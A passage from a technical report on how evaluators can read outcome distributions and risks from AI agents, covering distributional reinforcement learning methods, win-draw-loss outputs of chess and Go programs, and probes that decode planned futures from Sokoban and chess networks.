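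A finer grid reduces the problem. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if all true returns lie within the grid's range, the error remaining after learning has converged is at most the grid spacing divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount. The error is the integral of the squared difference between the learnt and true cumulative probabilities, which is also the amount by which the learnt distribution's expected CRPS exceeds the best possible. For C51 with a discount of 0.99, the limit is 0.4/0.01 = 40. This guarantees nothing about C51's accuracy at this discount, because two distributions on a range of length 20 can differ by at most 20 on this measure. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the grid would need 2,001 points.

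### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities with learnt returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, a network that outputs N returns for each action, each with a fixed probability of 1/N. Training adjusts the returns instead of the probabilities, so the method needs neither a preset range of returns nor a projection onto a grid.

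The i-th output estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of the i-th of N equal intervals of probability. Training uses the pinball loss from the previous section, with a target r + γz′ in place of the actual return, where z′ is one of the returns the network estimates for the next state.

In the example above, two quantiles, at levels 0.25 and 0.75, are enough. Their correct values are 0.5 and 1.5, which give exactly the right mean and variance. But quantiles can err in the opposite direction from C51 by omitting outcomes. The introduction described an action that yields 2 with probability 0.99 and −98 with probability 0.01. With 32 quantiles, the lowest level is 1/64 ≈ 0.016, which is above 0.01, so every quantile is 2, the decoded mean is 2 instead of 1, and the decoded variance is 0. With the 200 quantiles that Dabney and colleagues used on Atari, the two lowest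 levels, 0.0025 and 0.0075, would both have the value −98, and the distribution would be exact. In general, N quantiles can miss any loss with a probability below 1/(2N), however large the loss is.

Quantiles can also be ambiguous. If the return is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, any number between them is a valid median, and the pinball loss does not favour one over another. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* proves convergence for the basic algorithm, which stores separate estimates for each state, but notes that it may be able to converge to more than one set of estimates.

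Smoothing the loss creates a more serious difficulty. The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero error, so for neural networks Dabney and colleagues also tried a version that acts as an asymmetric squared error when the error is between −1 and 1. Minimising an asymmetric squared error gives expectiles, which lie closer to the mean than the extreme quantiles do. For the return of 0.5 or 1.5, the correct expectile at level τ is 0.5 + τ. A network with many outputs would spread them evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and their variance would be 0.083 instead of the correct 0.25.

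The smoothed version nevertheless had a higher median score over 57 Atari games, at 211% of the human baseline, compared with 199% for the version with the exact pinball loss and 178% for C51. A higher score is therefore not evidence that the decoded spread is more accurate.

### Implicit quantile networks

An implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the quantile level τ as an additional input and outputs the return at that level. During training, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues drew the levels at random between 0 and 1, so the trained network can estimate any quantile, and the number of outputs no longer limits the resolution. Accuracy depends on the size of the network and on its training, which may have included few examples of a rare loss.

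To study the worst cases, an evaluator can sample only low levels. Averaging the outputs for levels between 0 and 0.05 gives the mean of the worst 5% of returns, known as the conditional value at risk. For the action with the 1% chance of −98, the correct figure is

(0.01 × (−98) + 0.04 × 2)/0.05 = −18,

while for the introduction's safe action, which always yields 1, it is 1. An agent that maximised this measure would therefore choose the safe action. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues trained agents of this general kind, which choose actions by a reweighted average of the quantiles.

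The table shows how to read the main quantities from each method.

| | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Probabilities pᵢ of fixed returns zᵢ | N equally likely returns θᵢ | Return θ(τ) at any level τ |
| Mean, m | Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ | Average of the θᵢ | Average of θ(τ) over random τ between 0 and 1 |
| Variance | Σᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ − m)² | Average of (θᵢ − m)² | Average of (θ(τ) − m)² over the same τ |
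| Probability of a return of c or less | Sum of pᵢ for zᵢ ≤ c | Share of the θᵢ that are c or less | Share of the sampled θ(τ) that are c or less |
| Mean of the worst 5% | Average over the lowest 5% of probability | Average of the lowest 5% of the θᵢ | Average of θ(τ) for τ between 0 and 0.05 |

Basic quantile methods don't force the outputs to be in order, so the estimated 5% quantile may be higher than the estimated 10% quantile. An evaluator can sort the values before reading the tail. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants that enforce the order during training. It also describes a newer network by Jullien and colleagues that learns quantiles and expectiles together. Its estimate provably approaches the true distribution as the number of both grows without limit, but an evaluator can't use that proof to determine how large a particular trained network's error is.

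### Comparing the output with rollouts

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues checked their method against rollouts in a small gridworld with two rooms. Wind pushes the agent north, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount is 0.99. They fixed an optimal policy and ran 1,000 rollouts for a reference distribution of returns, then trained 32 quantiles over 10,000 episodes of the same policy. At the starting state, the Wasserstein distance between the learnt distribution and the reference fell during training, and the learnt distribution reproduced the reference's several peaks.

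Readers can also convert the return in this example into a number of steps. An agent that needs T more steps to reach the goal receives a return of about 0.99ᵀ, so a return of 0.82 means about 20 steps and a return of 0.67 means about 40. If the 5% quantile of the return is 0.67, 5% of episodes should take longer than 40 steps.

However, the test used the basic algorithm, with a separate set of quantiles for each state, a fixed policy and no neural network. On Atari, Dabney and colleagues compared only game scores. To rely on a large agent's distributions, an evaluator would have to repeat the rollout comparison for that agent. The 2026 work on sliced divergences, described in the previous section, includes such a comparison for its critics.

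### Clipped rewards and changing policies

An evaluator also has to check which rewards the distribution refers to. The deep Q-network clips every Atari reward to the range from −1 to 1 during training, so an enemy worth 10 points and one worth 200 both count as 1. Bellemare and colleagues used the same training regime for C51. The decoded distribution therefore describes the discounted number of scoring events, and the actual score may have a very different spread. If a designer clipped penalties in the same way, the distribution would not distinguish a minor fault from a catastrophe. C51's projection also moves every return above 10 or below −10 to the nearest end of its grid.

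The distribution also depends on the policy, which changes throughout training. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an agent that always moves from state x₁ to x₂, where it can choose between two final actions. One always yields 0, and the other yields 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, for a mean of ε.

If ε = 0.01, the second action is slightly better, and the correct distribution at x₁ gives equal probability to 1.01 and −0.99, with a variance of 1. If the network underestimates the second action's mean by 0.02, the agent will choose the first action, and the distribution at x₁ will put all its probability on 0. The mean at x₁ changes by only 0.01, but the variance drops from 1 to 0. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the means converge when the agent improves its policy in this way, but the distributions may not. When two actions have exactly the same mean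 return, the distribution can alternate between them forever.

Real networks change gradually, and Bellemare and colleagues believe that C51 in effect averages the distributions it encounters during training. This would make learning more stable, but it could also produce a distribution that doesn't match any single version of the agent's policy. For example, an equal mixture of the two cases above gives a return near 0 half the time, near 1 a quarter of the time, and near −1 a quarter of the time.

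The evaluator can avoid the problem by freezing the policy and continuing to train only the distribution, which is guaranteed to converge for a fixed policy, at least in the idealised setting of the proof. But this produces a new estimate. To explain a past action, the evaluator needs the distribution the network had at the time, even if it was flawed.

### Agents that ignore the spread

C51 and QR-DQN both choose the action with the highest mean, so the spread has no direct effect on their choices. Learning it still improves performance, and Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, trace part of the benefit to the training process. With an ordinary squared error, the gradient used to adjust the network grows with the prediction error, which can be very large when returns are large. With a C51-style loss, the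 gradient has an upper limit that depends only on the number of bins and the size of the input features. Sun and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model, and in their experiments distributional agents had smaller and less variable gradients.

On this account, an agent can benefit from learning a distribution even if the distribution is inaccurate, so the success of distributional agents is weaker evidence that their uncertainty estimates are good. An evaluator has better reason to attribute the spread to the agent when the agent uses its low quantiles to choose actions, as some IQN agents do, because errors in the spread can then change what the agent does. Even then, the distribution describes randomness in the returns and does not include the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates.

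### Histograms that do not describe returns

Some networks output a histogram over returns even though nobody trained them to predict a distribution. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tests several ways of doing this with critics trained by classification, and reports that such training, with the right loss, helps agents scale in Atari, robotic manipulation, chess and Wordle.

These critics first calculate a single target number, the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, and then turn it into a histogram. The two-hot method divides the probability between the two nearest grid points so that the histogram's mean equals the target. HL-Gauss places a Gaussian curve of fixed width around the target and gives each bin the area under the curve that falls within it. Both methods then train the critic on the histogram as if it were a set of class labels.

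The resulting histograms may reveal little, as three invented actions show. Each action gives a reward of 0.5, and the discount is again 0.5. The "chance now" action leads with equal probability to a state worth exactly 0 or one worth exactly 2. The "chance later" action always leads to the same state, from which the return is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The "no chance" action leads to a state from which the return is always 1. The table gives the probabilities that each method would assign to returns of 0, 1 and 2 after training. The Gaussian for HL-Gauss has a standard deviation of 0.8, and each bin extends 0.5 on either side of its grid point.

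| Action | True return | C51 | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance now | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.44, 0.28 |
| Chance later | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| No chance | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |

C51 correctly treats the first two actions alike and separates them from the third. Two-hot shows the spread only if the chance event happens during the next step, because averaging the next state's value removes all later uncertainty. Consistent with this, *Stop Regressing* identifies two-hot with one-step distributional reinforcement learning. HL-Gauss gives the same histogram for a risky action and one with a certain outcome, because almost all of the spread comes from the width the designer chose.

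That width is there to help the network learn. Two-hot performed worse than the other classification losses and ordinary squared error. *Stop Regressing* attributes this to two-hot's failure to spread probability to neighbouring bins. Designers therefore have a good reason to add spread that is unrelated to the environment.

If a critic outputs a histogram, an evaluator should first find out how its training targets were made. If that information is unavailable, the evaluator can check actions whose return is known and certain, such as the last move of a decided game, because any spread in the histogram there cannot come from the environment.

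### One return distribution, many futures

Even a perfectly accurate return distribution doesn't show how the agent gets that return. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel, whichever route it takes, and can choose between two equally long routes, one of which goes through a playground. The return distribution is the same whether the robot goes through the playground every time, half the time or never, so it can't show how likely the robot is to go through the playground.

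Yau and colleagues studied this problem for ordinary action values. Their 2020 paper, *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proves that in general one cannot recover the chain of events an agent intended when it chose an action from its action values afterwards. The information has to be collected while the agent learns, so they train a second record alongside the action values. This record stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and summing gives the agent's action values, so the record is consistent with them.

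In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. For each agent, they plotted the expected visits to each final outcome after taking another card, next to a simulation of what would actually happen. The expected visits reflect what the agent learnt in training, including its mistakes, so they help explain why the weaker agent plays badly and are closer to the agent's own expectations than any set of rollouts. But they are averages over possible futures, so they can hide differences between those futures.

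Suppose one agent enters one of two rooms at random and stays there, while another alternates between the rooms at every step. The first agent's expected visits are divided equally between the rooms, and the second's are divided almost equally. If one room gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives none, and the discount factor is 0.9, the first agent's return is either 10 or 0, while the second's is always about 5.

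Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, keep the futures apart. For each possible future, they record the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state:

M(S) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ 1{Xₖ is in S},

where Xₖ is the state after k steps and S is any set of states. Because the future is random, M is random too. Its distribution is the distributional successor measure. In their example of a T-shaped maze, a policy goes back, right or left at the fork with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The measure consists of three separate patterns of visits with those probabilities, while the older successor measure has only their weighted average.

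Anyone who has this distribution can choose a reward afterwards and calculate the return for each pattern of visits:

G = (1/(1 − γ)) × (average reward over the states in M).

The delivery robot's overseer could set the reward to 1 in the playground and 0 elsewhere. The probability that the return is above 0 is then the probability that the robot ever enters the playground. This requires no further training, but the reward must be determined by the state alone.

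In practice, Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the measure with a set of generative models, each of which produces the states of one kind of future. They tested this on a pendulum and in a continuous gridworld with random wind. They compared the predicted return distributions with rollouts for reward functions not used in training. The predictions were much closer to the rollouts than those from a learnt step-by-step simulator, whose errors accumulated over long episodes. They were also closer than predicting the true mean with no spread. In the gridworld, the predictions correctly showed that one policy was better on average and another was better in its worst 40% of returns.

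Like the quantile test, these experiments used small environments. The number of models also limits how rare an event the method can represent. With 20 equally weighted models, the smallest nonzero probability it can give to a separate kind of future is 5%. The models learn from records of the policy's behaviour, without using the agent's own value estimates or activations, so they can predict that the robot is likely to enter the playground even if nothing in the robot's network represents that risk.

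## Reading win, draw and loss chances from chess and Go networks

In chess and Go, the only reward comes at the end, so the return is the result of the game. Several programs output a probability for each possible result, which an evaluator can read without training a probe or choosing a grid of returns. Determining which games these probabilities describe is harder.

### From one expected score to three probabilities

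AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learnt chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, sums up a position in one number. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network with two outputs: a probability for each move and a value v. During self-play, both sides choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. When the game ends, its result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts v for the positions in the game to reduce

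(z − v)².

On average, this error is smallest when v equals the average result, which is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. AlphaGo Zero, the earlier program that played only Go, estimated the probability of winning, assuming no draws.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method, also used a single value at first. This value treats a draw as half a win, as its *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains. The software gained separate outputs for wins, draws and losses in February 2019, and every network since July 2019 has had them.

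*Chessformer* (2026) describes a current version of the win, draw and loss output. The network averages its activations over the 64 squares and passes the average through two small layers to produce three scores, which a softmax converts into probabilities. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the training label for each position is the final result of the self-play game it came from.

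The log loss on these labels is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies of the results. But few positions after the opening recur, so the network has to generalise from games with similar positions. If it cannot distinguish a winning attack from a losing one, it will assign both the same intermediate probabilities. Its probabilities therefore reflect both the variability of play and gaps in what the network has learned.

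A single result is also a noisy label for a whole game. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* reduces the noise by branching a game at uncertain positions and combining the results of the variations. Ten variations per game worked best, and the full method improved sample efficiency by 47% late in training on full-size Go boards. The branches resemble an evaluator's rollouts, but their results are used as training labels.

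### Equal scores, unequal risks

Leela reports its chances in parts per thousand, and its documentation gives the example 395, 324 and 281 for a win, a draw and a loss. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the expected score m and the variance are

m = w + ½d = 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557

variance = w + ¼d − m² = 0.395 + 0.081 − 0.310 = 0.166,

where w and d are the probabilities of a win and a draw. The standard deviation is about 0.41. A quiet position with 114 wins, 886 draws and no losses per thousand has the same expected score.

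| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's example | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.281 | 0.557 | 0.41 |
| Quiet position | 0.114 | 0.886 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.16 |

AlphaZero's value would be 0.114 for both. An expected score of 0.557 is compatible with any probability of losing from 0 to 0.443.

Leela's search normally compares expected scores, so it rates these two positions equally. A setting called the draw score changes this. In Armageddon chess, a draw counts as a win for Black, so it is worth −1 to White. On AlphaZero's scale, Leela's example is then worth 0.395 − 0.605 = −0.21 to White, while the quiet position is worth 0.114 − 0.886 = −0.77. A White player who must win should choose the riskier position. However, the developers found that the draw score had little effect on Leela's choice of openings.

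Two drawn games from the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) show the difference in real play. In game 53, the rival program Stockfish gave an evaluation of exactly 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela kept the probability of a draw below 0.5 until move 50 and gave both sides substantial chances of winning. In game 71, Leela rated a draw as very likely from early on. An evaluation of 0.0 is consistent with both cases, so it cannot distinguish a game either side could win from a likely draw. But the two results don't show that Leela's probabilities were accurate, since a draw is also quite likely at a probability of 0.4.

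### The chances for a single move

Leela's value output describes a position, but an overseer usually wants the outcome distribution for an action. The conversion is simple in chess because each move leads to exactly one new position. The evaluator makes the move, runs the network on the new position, and swaps the win and loss chances because the output is now from the opponent's perspective.

The numbers a program displays may also include the effects of search. Leela's example line comes from a search of 184 positions. In AlphaZero's search, the value of a move is an average over the positions reached through it, including those reached by replies the opponent is unlikely to choose. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations follow a good reply that leaves the program with a 10% chance of losing, and the other 10 follow a blunder that leaves it with no chance of losing. The average chance of losing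 is 9%, but against an opponent who always finds the good reply it is 10%. To read the network alone, the evaluator needs its output before any search.

### Whose games the chances describe

Chess involves no chance, so each position would have only one possible result if both sides played perfectly. Silver and colleagues note that experts believe the starting position is a draw. Yet Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* reports that several strong networks give the starting position a draw probability of only about 58%. The remaining 42% is the probability that one imperfect player beats the other.

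The players in the training games differ slightly from those an overseer would meet, because training games include deliberately random moves to show the network a variety of positions. If White is winning until a random blunder loses the game, labelling all the earlier positions as losses for White exaggerates the danger for a player who does not move at random. Leela's developers have adjusted the amount of randomness over the course of a game and now correct the labels for such blunders, with the stated aim of making the probabilities more realistic.

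The games may also come from another network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that the Leela network it studied learnt from the searches of an earlier model. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes two families of Leela networks. T networks learn from their own games, while J networks learn from the T networks' games, become stronger and play in tournaments. A J network that had learnt its labels perfectly would predict the results of players weaker than itself.

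Networks differ in the draw probability they assign to the starting position. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* lists common values from 0.43 to 0.65. Since the position is the same, the differences must come from the networks and the games they learnt from.

Leela can also rescale its probabilities for players of a given Elo rating, a measure of strength in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. The user enters a rating and, if the players are unequal, the difference between them. Lichess' *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* compares different settings on the same network and game. Setting the rating to 2800, the level of the best human players, lowered the estimated chance of a draw throughout the game. Specifying that Black was rated 100 points above White then raised Black's estimated chance of winning.

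The rating setting doesn't weaken Leela's play, so the rescaled chances for human players can depend on a combination that Leela's search finds but those players would overlook. Version 0.30 also converted ratings incorrectly. To simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300, users had to enter 2750 and 2550, so entering the real ratings made the difference twice as large as it should have been. Version 0.31 corrected this.

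An evaluator who wants the network's own estimate should therefore turn the rescaling off. The exception is when Leela plays with contempt, a feature that takes the rating difference into account, because the search then uses the adjusted chances and they affect which moves Leela chooses.

### Stockfish's fitted curves

Stockfish also displays chances of winning, drawing and losing, but it calculates them from a single evaluation. Its developers fit curves to the results of the program's own test games. If x is the evaluation in Stockfish's internal units, the probabilities are

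W = 1/(1 + e^((a − x)/b))

L = 1/(1 + e^((a + x)/b))

D = 1 − W − L.

Here a is the evaluation at which the chance of winning is 50%, and b controls how gradually that chance rises with the evaluation. Both depend on the material left on the board, counted as 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The two sides start with 78 points in total.

The developers refitted the curves on 1 September 2026, in pull request 7120. The commit note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), reports that they used 109 million positions from about 2 million games between versions of nearly equal strength. With 58 points of material, the new values are a = 304.2 and b = 60.6. At an even evaluation, x = 0, the chance of winning is

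1/(1 + e^(304.2/60.6)) ≈ 0.0066.

The chance of losing is the same, which leaves 98.7% for a draw. Leela's 58% describes a different position and different players, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Only about half of the positions in the data came from drawn games, because the test games start from lopsided openings, so the 98.7% doesn't mean that Stockfish nearly always draws against itself.

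The previous refit, in January 2026, raised the value of a at 58 points of material only from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). Its drop to 304 in this refit may reflect a change in how recent versions scale their evaluations. The developers state that the update affects only the displayed numbers. Stockfish scales its displayed evaluation so that a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859*, 2022). An advantage that it used to display as 0.78 pawns therefore now appears as about 1.00, but the program plays the same moves.

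The spread therefore comes from the decoding method. Stockfish's evaluation estimates who is ahead, and the fitted curves give how often such an advantage has led to a win. Two positions with the same evaluation and material always get the same chances, even if one is blocked and the other is full of tactics. Leela can give them different chances, as it did in the two TCEC games.

### Scores and expected errors in Go

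A game of Go ends with a difference in points, so a program can predict the score as well as the winner. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced KataGo, a program that outputs its chances of winning and a probability for each of 842 possible score differences, from −420.5 to 420.5.

Training uses two losses for this distribution. One is the log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the exact score. The other sums the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, so it is a discrete version of the CRPS. If a player wins by 10.5 points, the log loss is infinite both for a forecast that puts all its probability on 9.5 and for one that puts it all on 90.5, but the cumulative loss is 1 for the first and 80 for the second.

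Wu trained KataGo to predict scores mainly to speed up learning. A single win or loss doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, while the score and the final owner of each point give more specific feedback. In a shorter training run without these two kinds of target, KataGo took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

Unlike Leela's three numbers, the score distribution also provides a second estimate of the chance of winning. An evaluator can add the probabilities of all the positive scores and compare the total with the win output. This estimate depends on the spread of the distribution as well as its mean. For roughly bell-shaped distributions with a mean lead of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84% if the standard deviation is 2 points, but only 58% if it is 10.

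KataGo's search uses the spread when it chooses moves. The network has separate outputs for the mean and standard deviation of the score, which it learns by matching its own score distribution instead of real results. The search then adds a bonus for points to the value of winning. The bonus for a final score of s is

c × (2/π) × arctan((s − s₀)/19)

on a full-size board, where s₀ is the mean score predicted at the start of the search and c was initially 0.5. Because the curve flattens far from s₀, uncertain gains count for less. If s₀ is 0, a position with an expected lead of 10 points has an average bonus of about 0.15 when the standard deviation is 2 points, and about 0.105 when it is 20. An error in the standard deviation can therefore change KataGo's move. By the test applied earlier to agents that act on their low quantiles, this is good evidence that the spread belongs to the agent.

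KataGo also outputs estimates of how far its evaluation may be wrong. The 2020 network could predict how much the search's value for a position would vary, but training gave these predictions negligible or zero weight, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on them. A later release, described in KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!*, outputs two values, rawStWrError and rawStScoreError, which are the network's estimates of its own uncertainty about a position.

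The expected error gives different information from the chance of winning. Suppose KataGo gives Black a 50% chance in two positions. One is a balanced opening. In the other, two large groups are racing to capture each other, and a careful player could work out who wins. The expected error should be much larger in the race. An evaluator could test this output by searching each position for longer and checking whether the evaluation changes most where the expected error is largest.

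As in chess, the probabilities depend on who is playing. Wu, posting as lightvector, warned members of a Go forum that the meaning of a win rate depends heavily on the network that produced it. For example, he said the ELF network may give one side a 95% chance of winning after the other makes a small mistake in the opening. That estimate could be accurate for a game between two copies of ELF but badly wrong for one between two amateurs.

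### Predicting what Stockfish would say

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks whose output looks like a return distribution but has a different meaning. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. A standard formula from the chess site Lichess converted each evaluation into a win percentage:

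win % = 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)),

where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. The network divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and outputs a probability for each. To play, it chooses the move with the highest mean.

Each training label is a Stockfish evaluation rather than the result of a game, so a perfect predictor would put almost all its probability near that evaluation, however uncertain the game was. If the network can confidently predict that Stockfish would rate a dead draw as even, its output is a narrow peak at 50%. If it cannot predict whether Stockfish would rate a complicated sacrifice at 5% or 95%, it should put half its probability near each. The mean is 50% in both cases. The width of the output shows the network's uncertainty about Stockfish's evaluation, which is a form of ignorance because running Stockfish would remove it.

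Some of the width comes from the training method, again HL-Gauss. Ruoss and colleagues' formula gives the Gaussian a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin, or about 0.6 percentage points. The training method alone can produce a decoded spread of that size, but a spread of 20 points indicates that the network is uncertain.

The label "win percentage" obscures the difference between drawing and winning, and the number is closer to an expected score. At an evaluation of 0 the formula gives 50%, but by Stockfish's own curves the chance of winning such a position, with 58 points of material, is under 1%.

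The predicted chance of winning also assumes that a player as capable as Stockfish will finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate found by Stockfish as 100%, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five fall into the same bin. Their agent sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and occasionally drew or lost. It also couldn't detect the risk of a draw by repetition, because its input did not include earlier positions. The network may have predicted Stockfish's evaluation correctly in these games, but 100% was not the agent's own chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were above 99%.

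### Are the chances accurate?

The project papers and notes discussed here give no calibration error for any of these outputs. Leela's developers aim for realistic probabilities but give no measure of how close they have come. Wu reports KataGo's playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues report how often their networks choose Stockfish's best move, rank moves in the right order and solve puzzles. A 2021 Stockfish commit note, reproduced by Next Chess Move (2021), comes closest to a calibration result. It states that the curves fit the data from 10 million games quite well, but it includes no figure.

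Strong play doesn't show that a network's values are accurate. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on a game small enough to solve completely, then compared its value for every legal position with the true result. AlphaZero played optimally, but many of its values were badly wrong. Some had squared errors above 3.5. For a position that is really a win, that means a value below −0.87, or less than a 7% chance of winning if the game has no draws.

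Many of these positions may never arise in good play, which would explain how AlphaZero could misjudge them and still play perfectly. But in some cases its move output picked the winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Both outputs come from the same network, so an evaluator who reads only the value output can misreport the result the agent is about to achieve.

An evaluator could measure calibration directly with rollouts from a set of saved positions, though this takes some compute. Both sides should use the network and search settings that produced the training games to test what the output learnt, or the settings used in real matches to predict those. Both sides also need some randomness in their moves, or the games may repeat.

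Collecting positions from ordinary games takes less compute, but positions from the same game share its result, so their labels are not independent. Stockfish's 109 million positions came from 2 million games, about 53 positions per game. Playing many independent games from a single saved position avoids this problem. For Leela's example position, 400 such games would be enough to tell whether the draw probability of 0.324 was off by more than about 0.05.

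## Training a probe when the agent outputs no distribution

Many agents don't output probabilities for different outcomes. A game-playing network may output only its next move, and a language model only its next token. An evaluator then has to train a probe on the network's activations. Researchers have built several probes that recover the single future the agent goes on to follow. Recovering a distribution over possible futures requires different labels, a different probe output and a stricter test.

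### Probes that recover one planned future

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learnt the game on an 8 × 8 grid by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of how the game responds to a move. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid, so a probe can read one square at a time.

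For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent goes on to do, so Bush and colleagues had to wait for the end of each episode to label its earlier steps. The probe is linear. For each answer k it computes a score

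scoreₖ = wₖ · g

from the square's 32 activations g, and the highest score wins. Five answers take only 160 weights, which leaves the probe little room to work out a plan for itself.

These probes did far better than probes that saw only the raw board. The decoded directions usually form routes from boxes to targets when drawn over the whole grid. They became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute. The agent's behaviour also depends on these activations. In 98.8% of trials on specially built levels, adding the vectors wₖ to the last layer made the agent walk a longer route that the experimenters had chosen.

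In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and probed it on harder levels. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 100. The probe for box pushes scored 86.4 and predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, while the probe for the agent's own steps scored 72.3. Editing the activations that the probes read changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases for box pushes, but in only 7% for the agent's own steps. So a probe can read information that has little influence on what the agent does.

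For chess, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested whether Leela's network represents the player's next move but one, the move after the opponent's reply. The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not, each with a single best line of play. The probe knows the square t where the first move lands. It gives each of the 64 squares y a probability of being the landing square of the player's following move:

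P(y | t) ∝ exp((U h_y) · (V h_t)),

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. After layer 12 of 15, the likeliest square was the right one in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the success comes from what Leela learnt.

### What a single future leaves out

None of these results shows whether a network represents several possible futures at once and gives each a weight. Each position is labeled with only one future, and accuracy and F1 depend only on the probe's top answer. Suppose a Sokoban agent runs many times from the same position, with fresh random choices, and pushes a box left in 70% of the rollouts and up in 30%. A probe that gives these directions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same 70% accuracy as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

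The probes compute a probability for every answer, but these probabilities may not match the weights the agent gives the answers. A probe may split evenly between left and up because the agent goes left in half of the rollouts from this position and up in the other half. The same split can occur if the agent always goes left from this position and always goes up from another that the probe cannot distinguish from it. In that case, the split reflects only the probe's inability to distinguish the positions. Repeated rollouts from each position would distinguish the two cases, but the labels in these studies record only one future per position.

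The chess puzzles in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* are a particularly poor test of uncertainty because the researchers chose them for having only one good line. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the network compares different lines.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for competing plans. In one level, the probe first showed a box going down and right, and later a different route, so the network can change its plan. But they found no sign of two plans in the activations at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded that the network does not choose among rival plans, but with low confidence, because it might do so in a form their probes could not detect.

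*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to finding two futures represented in a network at once. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela's network gave each of two lines of play a probability of about one half. For one of the lines, he took the square where the player's second move would land and replaced the network's activations there with activations from an altered board. This often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that both lines were affecting the decision.

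The halves come from the network's move output; Cruz did not decode any weights from the activations. The two lines also begin with different moves, so the probabilities are how often the agent would choose each line. Outcome uncertainty concerns what happens after a given move, so a probe for it would fix that move and give a probability to each of the opponent's replies. Cruz's probes did find the opponent's moves in the activations, but again the labels were single best replies.

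### Where to read and what to output

To build a distribution probe, the evaluator first chooses the outcome, the action, the horizon and the policy the agent follows afterwards, as described earlier. The evaluator should then read the activations after the agent has committed to the action but before anything reveals the result. For a language model that runs commands, this is at the last token of the command, before the server responds.

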